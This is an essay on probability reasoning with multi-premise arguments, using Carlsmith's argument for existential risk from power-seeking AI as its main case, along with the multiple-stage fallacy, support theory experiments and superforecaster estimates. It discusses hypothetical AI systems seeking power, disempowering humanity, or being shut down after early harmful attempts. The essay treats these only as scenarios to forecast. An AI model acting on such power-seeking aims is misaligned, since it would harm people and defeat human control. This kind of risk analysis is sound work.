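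The last figure is too low to fit the others. For the shorter version to reach 5.14%, its third premise needs a probability of at least 0.0514 ÷ (0.65 × 0.35), or 22.6%. Carlsmith gives all his figures in multiples of five, and the next multiple up, 25%, would make the product 5.7%. He reports both results as "~5%", so the gap is within his rounding. It is also much smaller than the variation in his estimates. He writes that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind, and when he tries low and high values for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%.

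He also restates both versions as reasons to expect that things will go well. The three-premise version then has a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible, a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much harder to build if they are feasible, and an 80% chance that unsafe ones will not cause a catastrophe if the first two escapes fail. Multiplying these would give 18%, but any one of them is enough to avoid this kind of catastrophe, so the correct method is to add up the separate ways of escaping:

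0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545.

This equals 1 minus 0.0455, as it should. Carlsmith rewrote the argument to check himself for bias, since some people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, however many premises the argument has.

### Adding up uncertainties

The chain rule requires conditional probabilities, but people often have only a rough probability for each premise taken separately. Adams and Levine examine what follows from these separate probabilities alone in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. They define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. Their first theorem is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

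If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of each premise's probability of being false. So if six premises each have a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of at least 94%, however the premises are related.

The sum also works as a limit when each uncertainty is conditional on the earlier premises, as in Carlsmith's list. His uncertainties are

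0.35 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 2.15.

No probability can exceed 1, so an upper bound of 2.15 on the conclusion's uncertainty is uninformative. The bound also fails the rewriting test, because it changes when we merge premises. If we merge premises 1 and 2 and merge premises 4 to 6, it falls to 1.83. If we merge all six, it falls to 0.949, which is exactly the chance that at least one premise is false. All three bounds are correct, but only the last is informative, and we need to know that chance already to calculate it.

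Adams and Levine do give some support to people who worry about length. They remark that reasoning from two, three or four premises, as textbook examples do, is unlikely to lead to a highly improbable conclusion if each premise is highly probable. The same isn't true of arguments with many premises. If an argument needs all of its premises and each has a 10% chance of being false, then in the worst case, where no two premises are ever false together, ten premises are enough for the conclusion to have a probability of zero.

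Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies how adding premises to some standard forms of inference can also make the conclusion less precise, by widening the range of probabilities it could have. For example, if two claims each have a probability of 90% and nobody knows how they are related, the chance that both are true is somewhere between 80% and 90%. For six such claims, the range is 40% to 90%. Splitting a premise can widen the range in this way, but only for someone who forgets the original premise's probability.

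However, having many premises does no harm when the conclusion doesn't need all of them. In an example from Adams and Levine, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people which party they support, and 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude from these answers that exactly 629 of them are Democrats, because a single wrong answer could make this false. It is much safer to conclude from the same answers that at least 600 are, because this would still be true if 29 of the 629 had answered wrongly.

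### Measuring improbability in bits

People who want to add figures for premises instead of multiplying them can use logarithms. The improbability of a claim in bits is −log₂ P, where P is its probability. A claim with a probability of one half has 1 bit, the same as a fair coin landing heads, and a claim with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, the same as two heads in a row. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the chain rule becomes

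bits(A and B) = bits(A) + bits(B given A).

Carlsmith's six probabilities convert to 0.62, 0.32, 1.32, 0.62, 1.32 and 0.07 bits, which add up to about 4.28 before rounding. The chance that all six premises are true together is therefore a little lower than that of four heads in a row and higher than that of five. If we merge the premises into three as before, the probabilities are 52%, 40% and 24.7%, or 0.94, 1.32 and 2.02 bits, which still add up to 4.28. The total would also stay the same if someone split the argument into a hundred premises, though their conditional probabilities would have to average about 97%.

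Rewriting the list therefore leaves the total unchanged, but it can change how much each premise contributes. Suppose a list began with the claim that power-seeking APS systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. This claim already implies that such systems are possible, so a later premise about their feasibility would add nothing. In Carlsmith's order, the feasibility premise comes first and adds 0.62 bits. A critic may find that most of an argument's improbability comes from its third premise only because of the order in which the premises are listed.

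Carlsmith's three-premise version comes to 4.46 bits, less than a fifth of a bit away from his six-premise version. His low and high estimates of 1% and 40% differ by more than five bits. Disagreement about the facts matters far more here than the choice between three premises and six.

The total measures how improbable the premises are together, which is not the same as robustness.

### When more premises do lower the probability

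The best reason to pay attention to an argument's length is that adding a claim the earlier premises do not guarantee lowers the chance that the whole list is true. Suppose we add to Carlsmith's list the claim that a company based in California will build the first of the disempowering systems, and we give this a one-third chance if the other premises are true. The probability of the whole list then falls from 5.1% to 1.7%. If the new claim is independent of the others, we can simply multiply by the probability we would give it on its own.

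Rewriting the argument doesn't change this part of the case, because it depends on what the argument assumes. But the number of premises is a poor guide to how much that is. If we had written the claim about California into premise 5, the total would have fallen to 1.7% with the list still at six premises. Long premises therefore warrant as much caution as long lists. Carlsmith warns that stating an argument in very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true.

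The second reason is that people make mistakes when they reason, and Logan Zoellner objected that longer arguments give them more chances to do so. If each inference has an independent 2% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 11% for six inferences and about 22% for twelve. The worry is reasonable, and it can apply even when all the premises are true.

The risk of error depends on how much reasoning somebody has to do and how hard it is. In Carlsmith's argument, the inference from the six premises to the conclusion is trivial. The difficult reasoning is in the roughly forty pages that support the premises, and merging the premises into one sentence would not make those pages easier to check. Writing out an extra step can even reduce the risk of error, as it does when a student shows her working.

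If an argument contains an error, the reader should go back to what she would have believed without the argument, rather than assume its conclusion is false. Suppose she thinks catastrophe has a 5.1% chance if the reasoning is sound, and she allows an 11% chance that it is not. If she would otherwise have believed 1%, her estimate falls to about 4.7%. If she would otherwise have believed 10%, it rises to about 5.7%. Doubts about long reasoning therefore support the sceptic's view only if the sceptic's starting estimate was already lower than the argument's.

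The third reason is that specific stories are less probable than vague ones. "AI will cause a disaster" is at least as likely as any particular story about how it will do so. Carlsmith writes that the overall picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that he suspects visions of the future of this kind usually turn out to be wrong.

The logic survives rewriting, since a story stays equally specific however we divide it. But it is easy to count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith says that he tried, hazily, to include this concern in the probabilities he gave. A critic who multiplies those probabilities to get 5% and then lowers the result again because the story is so specific needs some reason to think that Carlsmith didn't allow for it enough. (The 5% also covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true.)

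### Plantinga's "dwindling probabilities"

The best-known dispute about this kind of multiplication comes from the philosophy of religion. In 2000, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that historical evidence alone cannot make the central doctrines of Christianity very probable. His target included the work of Richard Swinburne, another philosopher, who had argued for those doctrines partly on historical grounds. As Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, sets it out, Plantinga's chain has six links:

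1. God exists.
2. God would make some kind of revelation to humanity.
3. A reader could sensibly extend the teachings of Jesus to the central doctrines.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
5. By raising him, God endorsed his teachings.
6. Jesus founded a church that still exists and teaches the doctrines, and God preserves it from error.

Plantinga gave most of the links probabilities he considered generous, around 0.8 or 0.9 given the earlier links, but the product was only about 0.35. He called this the principle of dwindling probabilities.

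Part of his warning is right, and it applies to AI as well. People often decide that a claim is probable, begin to treat it as established, and move on to the next one. Someone who does this with six premises, each 90% likely given the ones before it, can end up 90% confident in the conclusion because they forget to carry the earlier doubts forward. The original figures imply only 53%, the product of the six probabilities.

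Swinburne accepts that "The more you say, the more you are likely to make a mistake," but replies that the loss of probability may be very small. Suppose someone takes 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finds them all red. It seems reasonable to estimate a 90% chance that all 100 are red. That conclusion contains ten further claims, one for each remaining widget, so their conditional probabilities must average about 99%. A page of a good history book about Julius Caesar also contains many claims, which may well all be true. How much probability a chain loses depends on the evidence and on how well the claims fit together, and Swinburne thinks that "No worthwhile general point can be made" about it.

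He also points out that the conclusion could be true even if one of the intermediate links is false, so Plantinga's product is a minimum for the probability of the conclusion. His more important objection is that probabilities have to dwindle along a chain only if the evidence stays the same. If each new claim comes with new evidence, the longer list of claims can be more probable, given all the evidence, than the first claim was at the start.

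The philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew made this point against Alvin Plantinga with an example about him. Someone who had never heard of Plantinga would give a low probability to the claim that a philosopher with his name, job and theories exists. Suppose that person then gets an email from someone who introduces himself as Alvin Plantinga, describes himself that way and asks a question. The person now has good reason to believe both that Plantinga exists and that he sent the email. The second claim entails the first, so it can't be more probable than the first at any one time. But after the email arrives, both claims can be more probable than the first was before, because the email is evidence for both.

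The McGrews therefore objected to fixing the probability of God's existence before looking at the evidence for the resurrection, since that evidence bears on both claims. One can accept this point about method without agreeing with them about the strength of the historical evidence. Lydia McGrew later answered a related argument by Thomas Crisp in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018). She objects that Crisp tries to evaluate a concrete argument a priori, and that the same reasoning would be absurd if we applied it to our acquaintance with other people.

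Evidence can work the same way for AI. If engineers built a system with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, and it tried to seize power during a test, the result would support Carlsmith's first premise and several of the later ones at once. The 65% he gave the first premise in 2021 would no longer limit the probability of the whole list. His own estimate has already risen while the argument kept the same six premises. In May 2022, he added a note to his report putting his overall probability of catastrophe above 10%, at least double the original figure.

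## How the number of steps sways the people who estimate

The number of premises can change people's estimates even when it makes no logical difference. Splitting a premise leaves the probability of the whole argument unchanged only if the reader adjusts every figure to match, and people are bad at this. A reader who answers "about 60%" to most questions about the future will give the argument a 36% chance if it has two premises and less than 5% if it has six, even if both versions assume exactly the same things.

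### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each stage a 50% chance. Multiplied together, these give about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

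In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate how people can make almost anything look improbable by listing many stages, giving each one a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. He thinks this method usually involves three errors.

One mistake is to multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages. Silver was probably imagining the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have imagined a Trump who had already been winning for months. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to condition on the earlier stages is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one, so their conditional probabilities stay too close to their original ones.

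Another error is to forget that there may be ways to reach the outcome without some of the listed stages. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error affected Silver's forecast much.

The last error is avoiding extreme probabilities. The market gave Trump a 74% chance of getting through the final two stages, which implied roughly 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for winning the convention once he had them. Without a market to cite, anyone who gave those figures would have sounded overconfident. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake. He also warns that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages.

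Trump's nomination is weak evidence for any of this, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. The comparison between 25% and 74% is more useful, because it tests what Silver's figures implied once the early stages were over. But besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, the traders had seen how many votes he was getting and how his rivals were doing.

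Several commenters on the post disliked the word "fallacy". One asked whether the fallacy was dividing an event into stages at all or making the particular mistakes Yudkowsky described. If it is the latter, a critic has to find one of those mistakes in a given estimate and can't infer it from the number of stages. Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

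### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty probabilities to estimate his chances of benefiting from cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything earlier in the list having gone well. For example, his figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business covered only cases in which society had not collapsed first. He also gave a low probability to brain simulation being too expensive, since a civilisation able to simulate his brain would probably have very cheap computers.

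Kaufman could think of only one serious alternative to scanning and simulating the brain, reviving the body itself, and he gave that less than a 0.1% chance. He wanted cryonics to work, so he was not a sceptic looking for a low number. He chose a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

He conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and fully take into account what you would learn from them. He calls this a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how large the problem could be. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that his freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that somebody develops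 the technology for revival. Each later probability needs a similar adjustment.

Kaufman still thinks staged estimates are a good tool in general. His main example is the conversion funnel, the series of steps that leads a person from, say, seeing an advertisement to buying the product. Businesses estimate the share of people who continue at each step and multiply those shares. According to Kaufman, this works pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate.

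The example supports the method, but it is a favourable case because a shop can measure the conditional probability directly, by counting how many of the customers who reached the checkout went on to pay. Forecasters have no such data on civilisations that built APS systems and then kept or lost control of them, so they have to imagine each stage. Kaufman agrees that people find this hard.

### Lists of alternatives

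The same habits produce the opposite error when any one item on a list is enough to bring about the outcome. Kaufman imagines someone who gives 50% each to "we go to war", "we go to war with Russia" and "we go to war with China". Unless the only possible war is against both countries at once, the last two figures imply that war is more than 50% likely. Kaufman had made a similar mistake in the first version of his cryonics model, which had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave him a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons.

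Every list of stages on the way to a catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares considers a person who gives each stage 50% to sound reasonably uncertain. That person would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 64 with six stages, but at 1 in 8 with three. Carlsmith got matching answers when he restated his premises as reasons for optimism, but this did not reassure Soares, because the restated list has the same divisions as the original and would share any error that comes from them.

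Pessimists can benefit from this too. Harms asks readers to imagine someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, given survival up to then. This person knows nothing about the year 2093, but a 99% chance of surviving it sounds modest enough. Yet 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%, so the estimates together imply about a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

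### Experiments on unpacking

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people tend to judge the longer description more probable. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases a description covers "unpacking". They also found that unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less probable.

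Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, looked for the effect in doctors. They asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list. All knew their answers should add up to 100%.

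The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The doctors with the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69%, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the doctors with the short list had probably not thought of every disease, or had given little weight to the ones they did think of.

The researchers also described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of just one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of the four has to happen, so the answers should total 100%, but they totalled 164%. Forgetting can't explain this, because every physician knew the patient might live for a different length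 of time. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about.

The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, those asked whether the same patient would survive his hospital stay gave an average probability of 78%, and those asked whether he would die there gave 21%.

The length of a list also affected what students recommended. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 Toronto students and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

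These experiments concern lists of alternatives, while the multiple-stage fallacy concerns lists of things that all have to happen. They are relevant because the failure of any premise in a chain is one way the catastrophe could be avoided, so a list of premises is also a list of alternatives. Support theory predicts that readers will think prevention more likely if a writer replaces "something will probably prevent the catastrophe" with five named ways of preventing it, and that they will think extinction more likely if a writer names five ways for an AI to kill everybody.

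A more detailed description can make an estimate better or worse. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors unpack broad categories, because this can remind them of diseases they have overlooked. But in Tel Aviv, every group gave its outcome a higher probability than the frequency in published studies. The effect is also not universal. When Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared packed and unpacked descriptions and varied how typical the named examples were, their results contradicted support theory's prediction.

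### Where people start from

Another line of research helps explain why people give middling answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the possibilities a question lists. They suggest that people typically start by giving each listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The probabilities therefore depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence.

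Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated some of the best-known experiments on this, which Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had published in 2003. Their 603 American participants answered questions in one of two wordings that described the same event. Some were asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. Others were asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day.

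| Event | Equal split, yes-or-no wording | Median answer | Equal split, many-way wording | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
| A sports result | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| A business result | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| A weather event covering five of seven possibilities | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A candidate gets a job offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

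In every row, the wording with the higher equal split also has the higher median. In the fourth row, that is the many-way wording. If that wording simply made people give lower answers, its median should have been lower there too. The job question gave participants some real information, an extract from a letter of recommendation, and the wording still made a difference of 20 percentage points.

For the business question, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The wording also made no clear difference when participants chose between a certain payment and a riskier bet. With the yes-or-no wording, 21% took the bet, and with the many-way wording, 24% did. Espinosa (2025), who assessed the study for publication, accepted it as a successful replication in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* but noted that the effects were weaker than in 2003.

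Each premise in a numbered argument is a yes-or-no question, so a reader who knows little about it may start near 50% and not move far enough. This is an inference from the experiments, since the participants judged single events, not chains of premises. They also moved a long way from 50% when they could use ordinary knowledge. But the inference fits Yudkowsky's observation that people favour middling figures.

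If people's estimates are pulled towards 50%, a longer list of premises does not always make the final answer too low. The pull lowers the estimate for a premise that deserves 95% and raises it for one that deserves 2%. A reader who gives 50% to each of six premises gets 1.6%, which is too low if the catastrophe really has a 20% chance and too high if it has a 0.1% chance. Adding premises lowers the answer, but whether this makes it less accurate depends on the true probability.

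### Bentham's Bulldog's two estimates

Bentham's Bulldog has estimated the danger from AI twice, using a different number of steps each time. *The Basic Case For Doom* has four steps. He gives 50% to people building superintelligent AI in the next decade, 60% to its having long-term goals, 30% to people being unable to align it (give it the goals they want), and 70% to an unaligned system killing everyone or doing something similarly bad. The product is 6.3%. He also tells readers that assigning 50% to every step gives one in sixteen, or about 6%, which is almost the same as the result from his own considered estimates.

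His other estimate comes from his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Here he lists five ways in which humanity might escape:

1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training is enough to align them (70%).
3. If it isn't, more sophisticated methods succeed (70%).
4. If those fail too, the AI's early attempts at something terrible alarm people, and they shut it down (60%).
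5. If they don't, the AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he multiplies 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 and gets 2.6%. Grouping the stages by subject makes the two estimates easier to compare.

| What has to happen | Four-step case | Five-stage review |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent AI with goals | 50% × 60% = 30% (next decade) | 90% (at any time) |
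| Nobody aligns it | 30% | 30% × 30% = 9% |
| It kills everyone, or does something about as bad | 70% | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| All of these | 6.3% | 2.6% |

In the four-step case, failure to align AI is one premise with a probability of 30%. His discussion of that step covers both the current method and other proposals, so it seems to include everything in stages 2 and 3 of the review. In the review, he gives those two stages 30% each, so their combined probability is 9%. If he had kept them as a single stage at 30%, the review's total would have been 8.6% instead of 2.6%.

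The figures can't all be right. If alignment has a 30% chance of failing overall, and sophisticated methods have a 30% chance of failing once ordinary training has failed, then ordinary training would have to be certain to fail. He may have changed his mind. He wrote both pieces after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but he doesn't mention in either one a discovery about alignment that would cut the risk by more than two thirds. He did once revise the review after learning that people could probably run an AI model on a personal computer, raising the chance that an AI could kill everyone from 70% to 80%. That changed the total by about 0.3 percentage points, while dividing alignment into two stages changes it by six percentage points.

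The estimates also differ in their time span and scope. When Harms asked about the 90%, Bentham's Bulldog said he meant any time "till the very distant future". This makes the lower total more puzzling, because a catastrophe at any time can't be less likely than one caused by AI built in the next decade. With the review's 90% and the other two figures from the four-step case, the total would be 18.9%. But the review's 2.6% covers only catastrophes from misaligned AI, and he puts the chance of people using AI to cause one at about 8%. The four-step case also has no separate stage for a shutdown after early warnings, and perhaps he had not considered that possibility when he chose 70%. If so, that part of the drop reflects an additional reason for optimism, not how he divided the argument.

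### Harms's criticism and the blogger's defence

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He pointed out that his estimate for each stage assumed the earlier ways of avoiding disaster had failed. He also argued that AI differs from Silver's forecast, because a candidate who wins the first three stages will very likely win the rest, whereas an AI that people have failed to align might still give itself away or be too weak to kill everyone. He noted that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities.

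Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thinks this estimate suffers from all three of Yudkowsky's errors. His most convincing example concerns alignment. One of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at stage 3 is that engineers can direct an AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for the behaviour they want. But stage 3 matters only if ordinary training, which relies on reinforcement learning, has already failed, so the same evidence raises Bentham's Bulldog's confidence twice. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total at 2.6%, but a single claim of 91% is much bolder than two claims of 70%, and a reader is more likely to ask what supports it.

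A simple model shows how much proper conditioning can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and sophisticated methods each have a 95% chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Each therefore starts with a 70% chance of working, as in the review. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the sophisticated methods work drops to about 49%. The chance that both fail is then 15%, instead of the 9% it would be if the failures were independent, and the total rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. The numbers are invented, but any common cause of failure has the same kind of effect.

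Harms also objects to a remark that there is considerable uncertainty about many steps if we take "the outside view" on each one, which means estimating from how similar cases have usually gone. But by stage 4, the forecaster is supposed to be imagining a world in which people have built superintelligent agents and two kinds of alignment have failed, and there are no similar cases. A forecaster who gives a figure like 60% at that point may be doing little more than trying to sound moderate.

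On missing routes, he argues that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the five escapes succeeds. Most superintelligent systems might be aligned, for instance, while a single power-hungry one holds humanity hostage with a weapon. People might also lose control gradually as they compete with one another. These cases show that 2.6% is too low as an estimate of all the danger from advanced AI, though it could still be right for the scenario it describes.

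Part of Harms's criticism may rest on a misunderstanding. He took ordinary training to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and doubted that developers would rely on it for superintelligent AI. A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replied that the blogger had used the term loosely for current methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of the relevant section might fail if so. But the looser reading makes the double counting worse. If stage 2 already covers current methods in general, then most of today's techniques have failed by stage 3, and the forecaster should expect less from improved versions of them.

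### The superforecasters' estimates

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. In the final round, in May 2023, their median estimates for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their median estimate for all six being true was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's earlier estimate of about 5%.

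Multiplying the six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the superforecasters' overall figure. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not match any superforecaster's chain estimate. The gap therefore doesn't mean that any of them made an arithmetic mistake.

The superforecasters also answered some questions that did not use Carlsmith's premises. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so the difference between it and the 1% can't all be attributed to the six premises. Without that assumption, the 6% becomes 0.40 × 0.06, or 2.4%.

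The remaining gap between 1% and 2.4% may have nothing to do with the number of premises, because the two figures are about different events. The question with the later deadline allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe and does not require it to follow Carlsmith's route. The technologies also differ, as the superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 but AGI only 40%. The 2.4% also leaves out any catastrophe from AGI that arrives after 2070, so it isn't a complete estimate for the period up to 2200.

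A better test would ask the same person to estimate the same event both stage by stage and directly. The survey included a question of this kind, which described the worry about multiple stages and asked forecasters whether the product of their six probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given for the whole scenario directly. A forecaster who notices a large difference then has to work out which figure to change.

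The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three, so they did not simply choose moderate figures for every premise. They gave 5% to premise 5, that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, while he gave it 40%. That difference alone lowers the product by a factor of eight, even though both used the same list of premises.

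### Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%

Soares also used Carlsmith's premises but reached a much higher estimate. For the three-premise version, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 5%, Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even this was a little low, partly because he believed the premises left out some routes to catastrophe.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a product of the format. A person who gives every premise 50% would get about 1.6% from six premises and 12.5% from three, and 5% is between the two. If he was right, Carlsmith's estimate should have risen about eightfold when he went from six premises to three, but it fell slightly. Carlsmith may have adjusted the shorter version to agree with the longer one, especially as Soares and his colleagues had criticised a draft. Even so, Carlsmith's published figures don't show the pattern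 Soares described.

Soares tried the experiment on himself. He quickly assigned probabilities to the six-premise version and got 69%, eight percentage points lower than with three premises. He took this as a sign that he was not immune to the fallacy. The drop is in the direction he predicted, but it is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith, whose total for the same three premises is about a seventeenth of Soares's.

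To correct for the format, Soares recommends also listing what must all go right for humanity to survive. His example lists three conditions, which are at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Cautious probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse those figures, but he wants forecasters to notice that equally modest probabilities can produce a frightening answer or a comforting one, and to reconcile the two.

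Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that humanity might survive without all three, since a research community that is not very competent could still solve an easy problem. In his view, arguments differ in how many separate things they really require, and a good list should reflect this. The prediction "You will win the lottery, and then lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you" requires several unlikely things, and it would be silly to object to listing them. When one underlying cause makes several stages likely together, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise. Silver's list, for example, might have included the claim that Trump was a very effective campaigner, along with some allowance for his winning even if he was not.

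The difference between 5% and 77% comes mainly from the last of the three premises, that unsafe systems, once deployed, will disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives it 20% and Soares 95%. Carlsmith can imagine an AI causing a limited disaster, perhaps killing 50 million people, after which governments would ban the research or even threaten to bomb countries that continued it. He mentions the public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares thinks an AI able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone, so a limited disaster is unlikely to come first. He also thinks people would waste the warning if they got one, as he believes they did after the coronavirus pandemic, when governments did not even ban laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

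## Finding the points where the argument can fail

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% are both estimates of the probability that every premise on a list is true. An argument's robustness depends on how much danger would remain if one premise were false, which neither figure measures. A reader can check this with a removal test, supposing each claim false in turn and estimating how probable the conclusion still is. She can then ask which claims would probably be false together.

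The earlier argument has premises about consciousness, planning and conflicting goals. The danger is about as great if AI systems never become conscious, but most of it disappears if they never become better than people at planning. Both claims are listed as premises, but only the one about planning is a failure point, meaning that the conclusion would lose most of its support if that claim were false.

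For a conclusion C and a claim A, the laws of probability give

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A).

The removal test estimates the chance of a catastrophe if premise A is false. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being true, and a catastrophe has a 10% chance if it is. If a catastrophe would still have an 8% chance without A, the total risk is 9.2%, and refuting A only lowers it to 8%. If a catastrophe would have only a 0.5% chance without A, the total risk is 6.2%, and refuting A cuts it to about a twelfth of that.

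How much risk remains if a premise is false can depend on why it is false. Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives to build APS systems could be false because simpler software does the same work more cheaply, or because governments punish anyone who builds such systems, and these two worlds may not be equally safe. A reader has to consider the most likely ways for the premise to be false and weigh each by how likely it is.

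The claims to worry about are those that are both doubtful and hard for the argument to do without. An argument can also depend on claims that few people doubt. For example, every argument about AI in 2070 would fail if the world ran out of electricity, but hardly anyone expects that to happen.

### Series, parallel structure and cut sets

Reliability engineers use minimal cut sets to describe how a machine can fail. A cut set is a group of components whose joint failure stops the machine, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would also do so. For example, a hospital ventilator might get its power through one cable, which can draw on either the mains or a generator. The mains and the generator are in parallel, because either is enough. The cable is in series with the pair, because the ventilator stops without it. The ventilator's two minimal cut sets are therefore the cable alone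 and the mains together with the generator.

A minimal cut set is a group of claims that would leave an argument's conclusion without support if they were all false, and that contains no smaller group with the same effect. Carlsmith's argument needs all six of its premises, so each is a minimal cut set by itself. The 15 premises of LeCun's case against catastrophic risk form three routes, any one of which is enough to support the conclusion. If the routes share no premises, every minimal cut set contains three claims, one from each route. Refuting a single premise would then not defeat LeCun's argument, even though it has more than twice as many premises as Carlsmith's.

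Many arguments mix the two structures. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. To show that this disaster won't happen, a critic has to rule out the third condition and at least one of the other two.

A single premise can also have several independent reasons supporting it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the research institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, claims that an AI capable of scientific and engineering work could quickly outperform humans. It lists several advantages such an AI might have, including speed and mathematical ability, and argues that many of them would be enough without the others, so refuting one would not refute the claim. But if the claim itself were refuted, the number of reasons given for it would not help the rest of the argument.

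Adams and Levine used this idea to give each premise a number, called its essentialness. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal cut set that contains the premise, or 0 if no minimal cut set does. (They call cut sets "essential sets of premises".) If the ventilator's parts were premises, the cable would have an essentialness of 1, and the mains and the generator would have ½ each.

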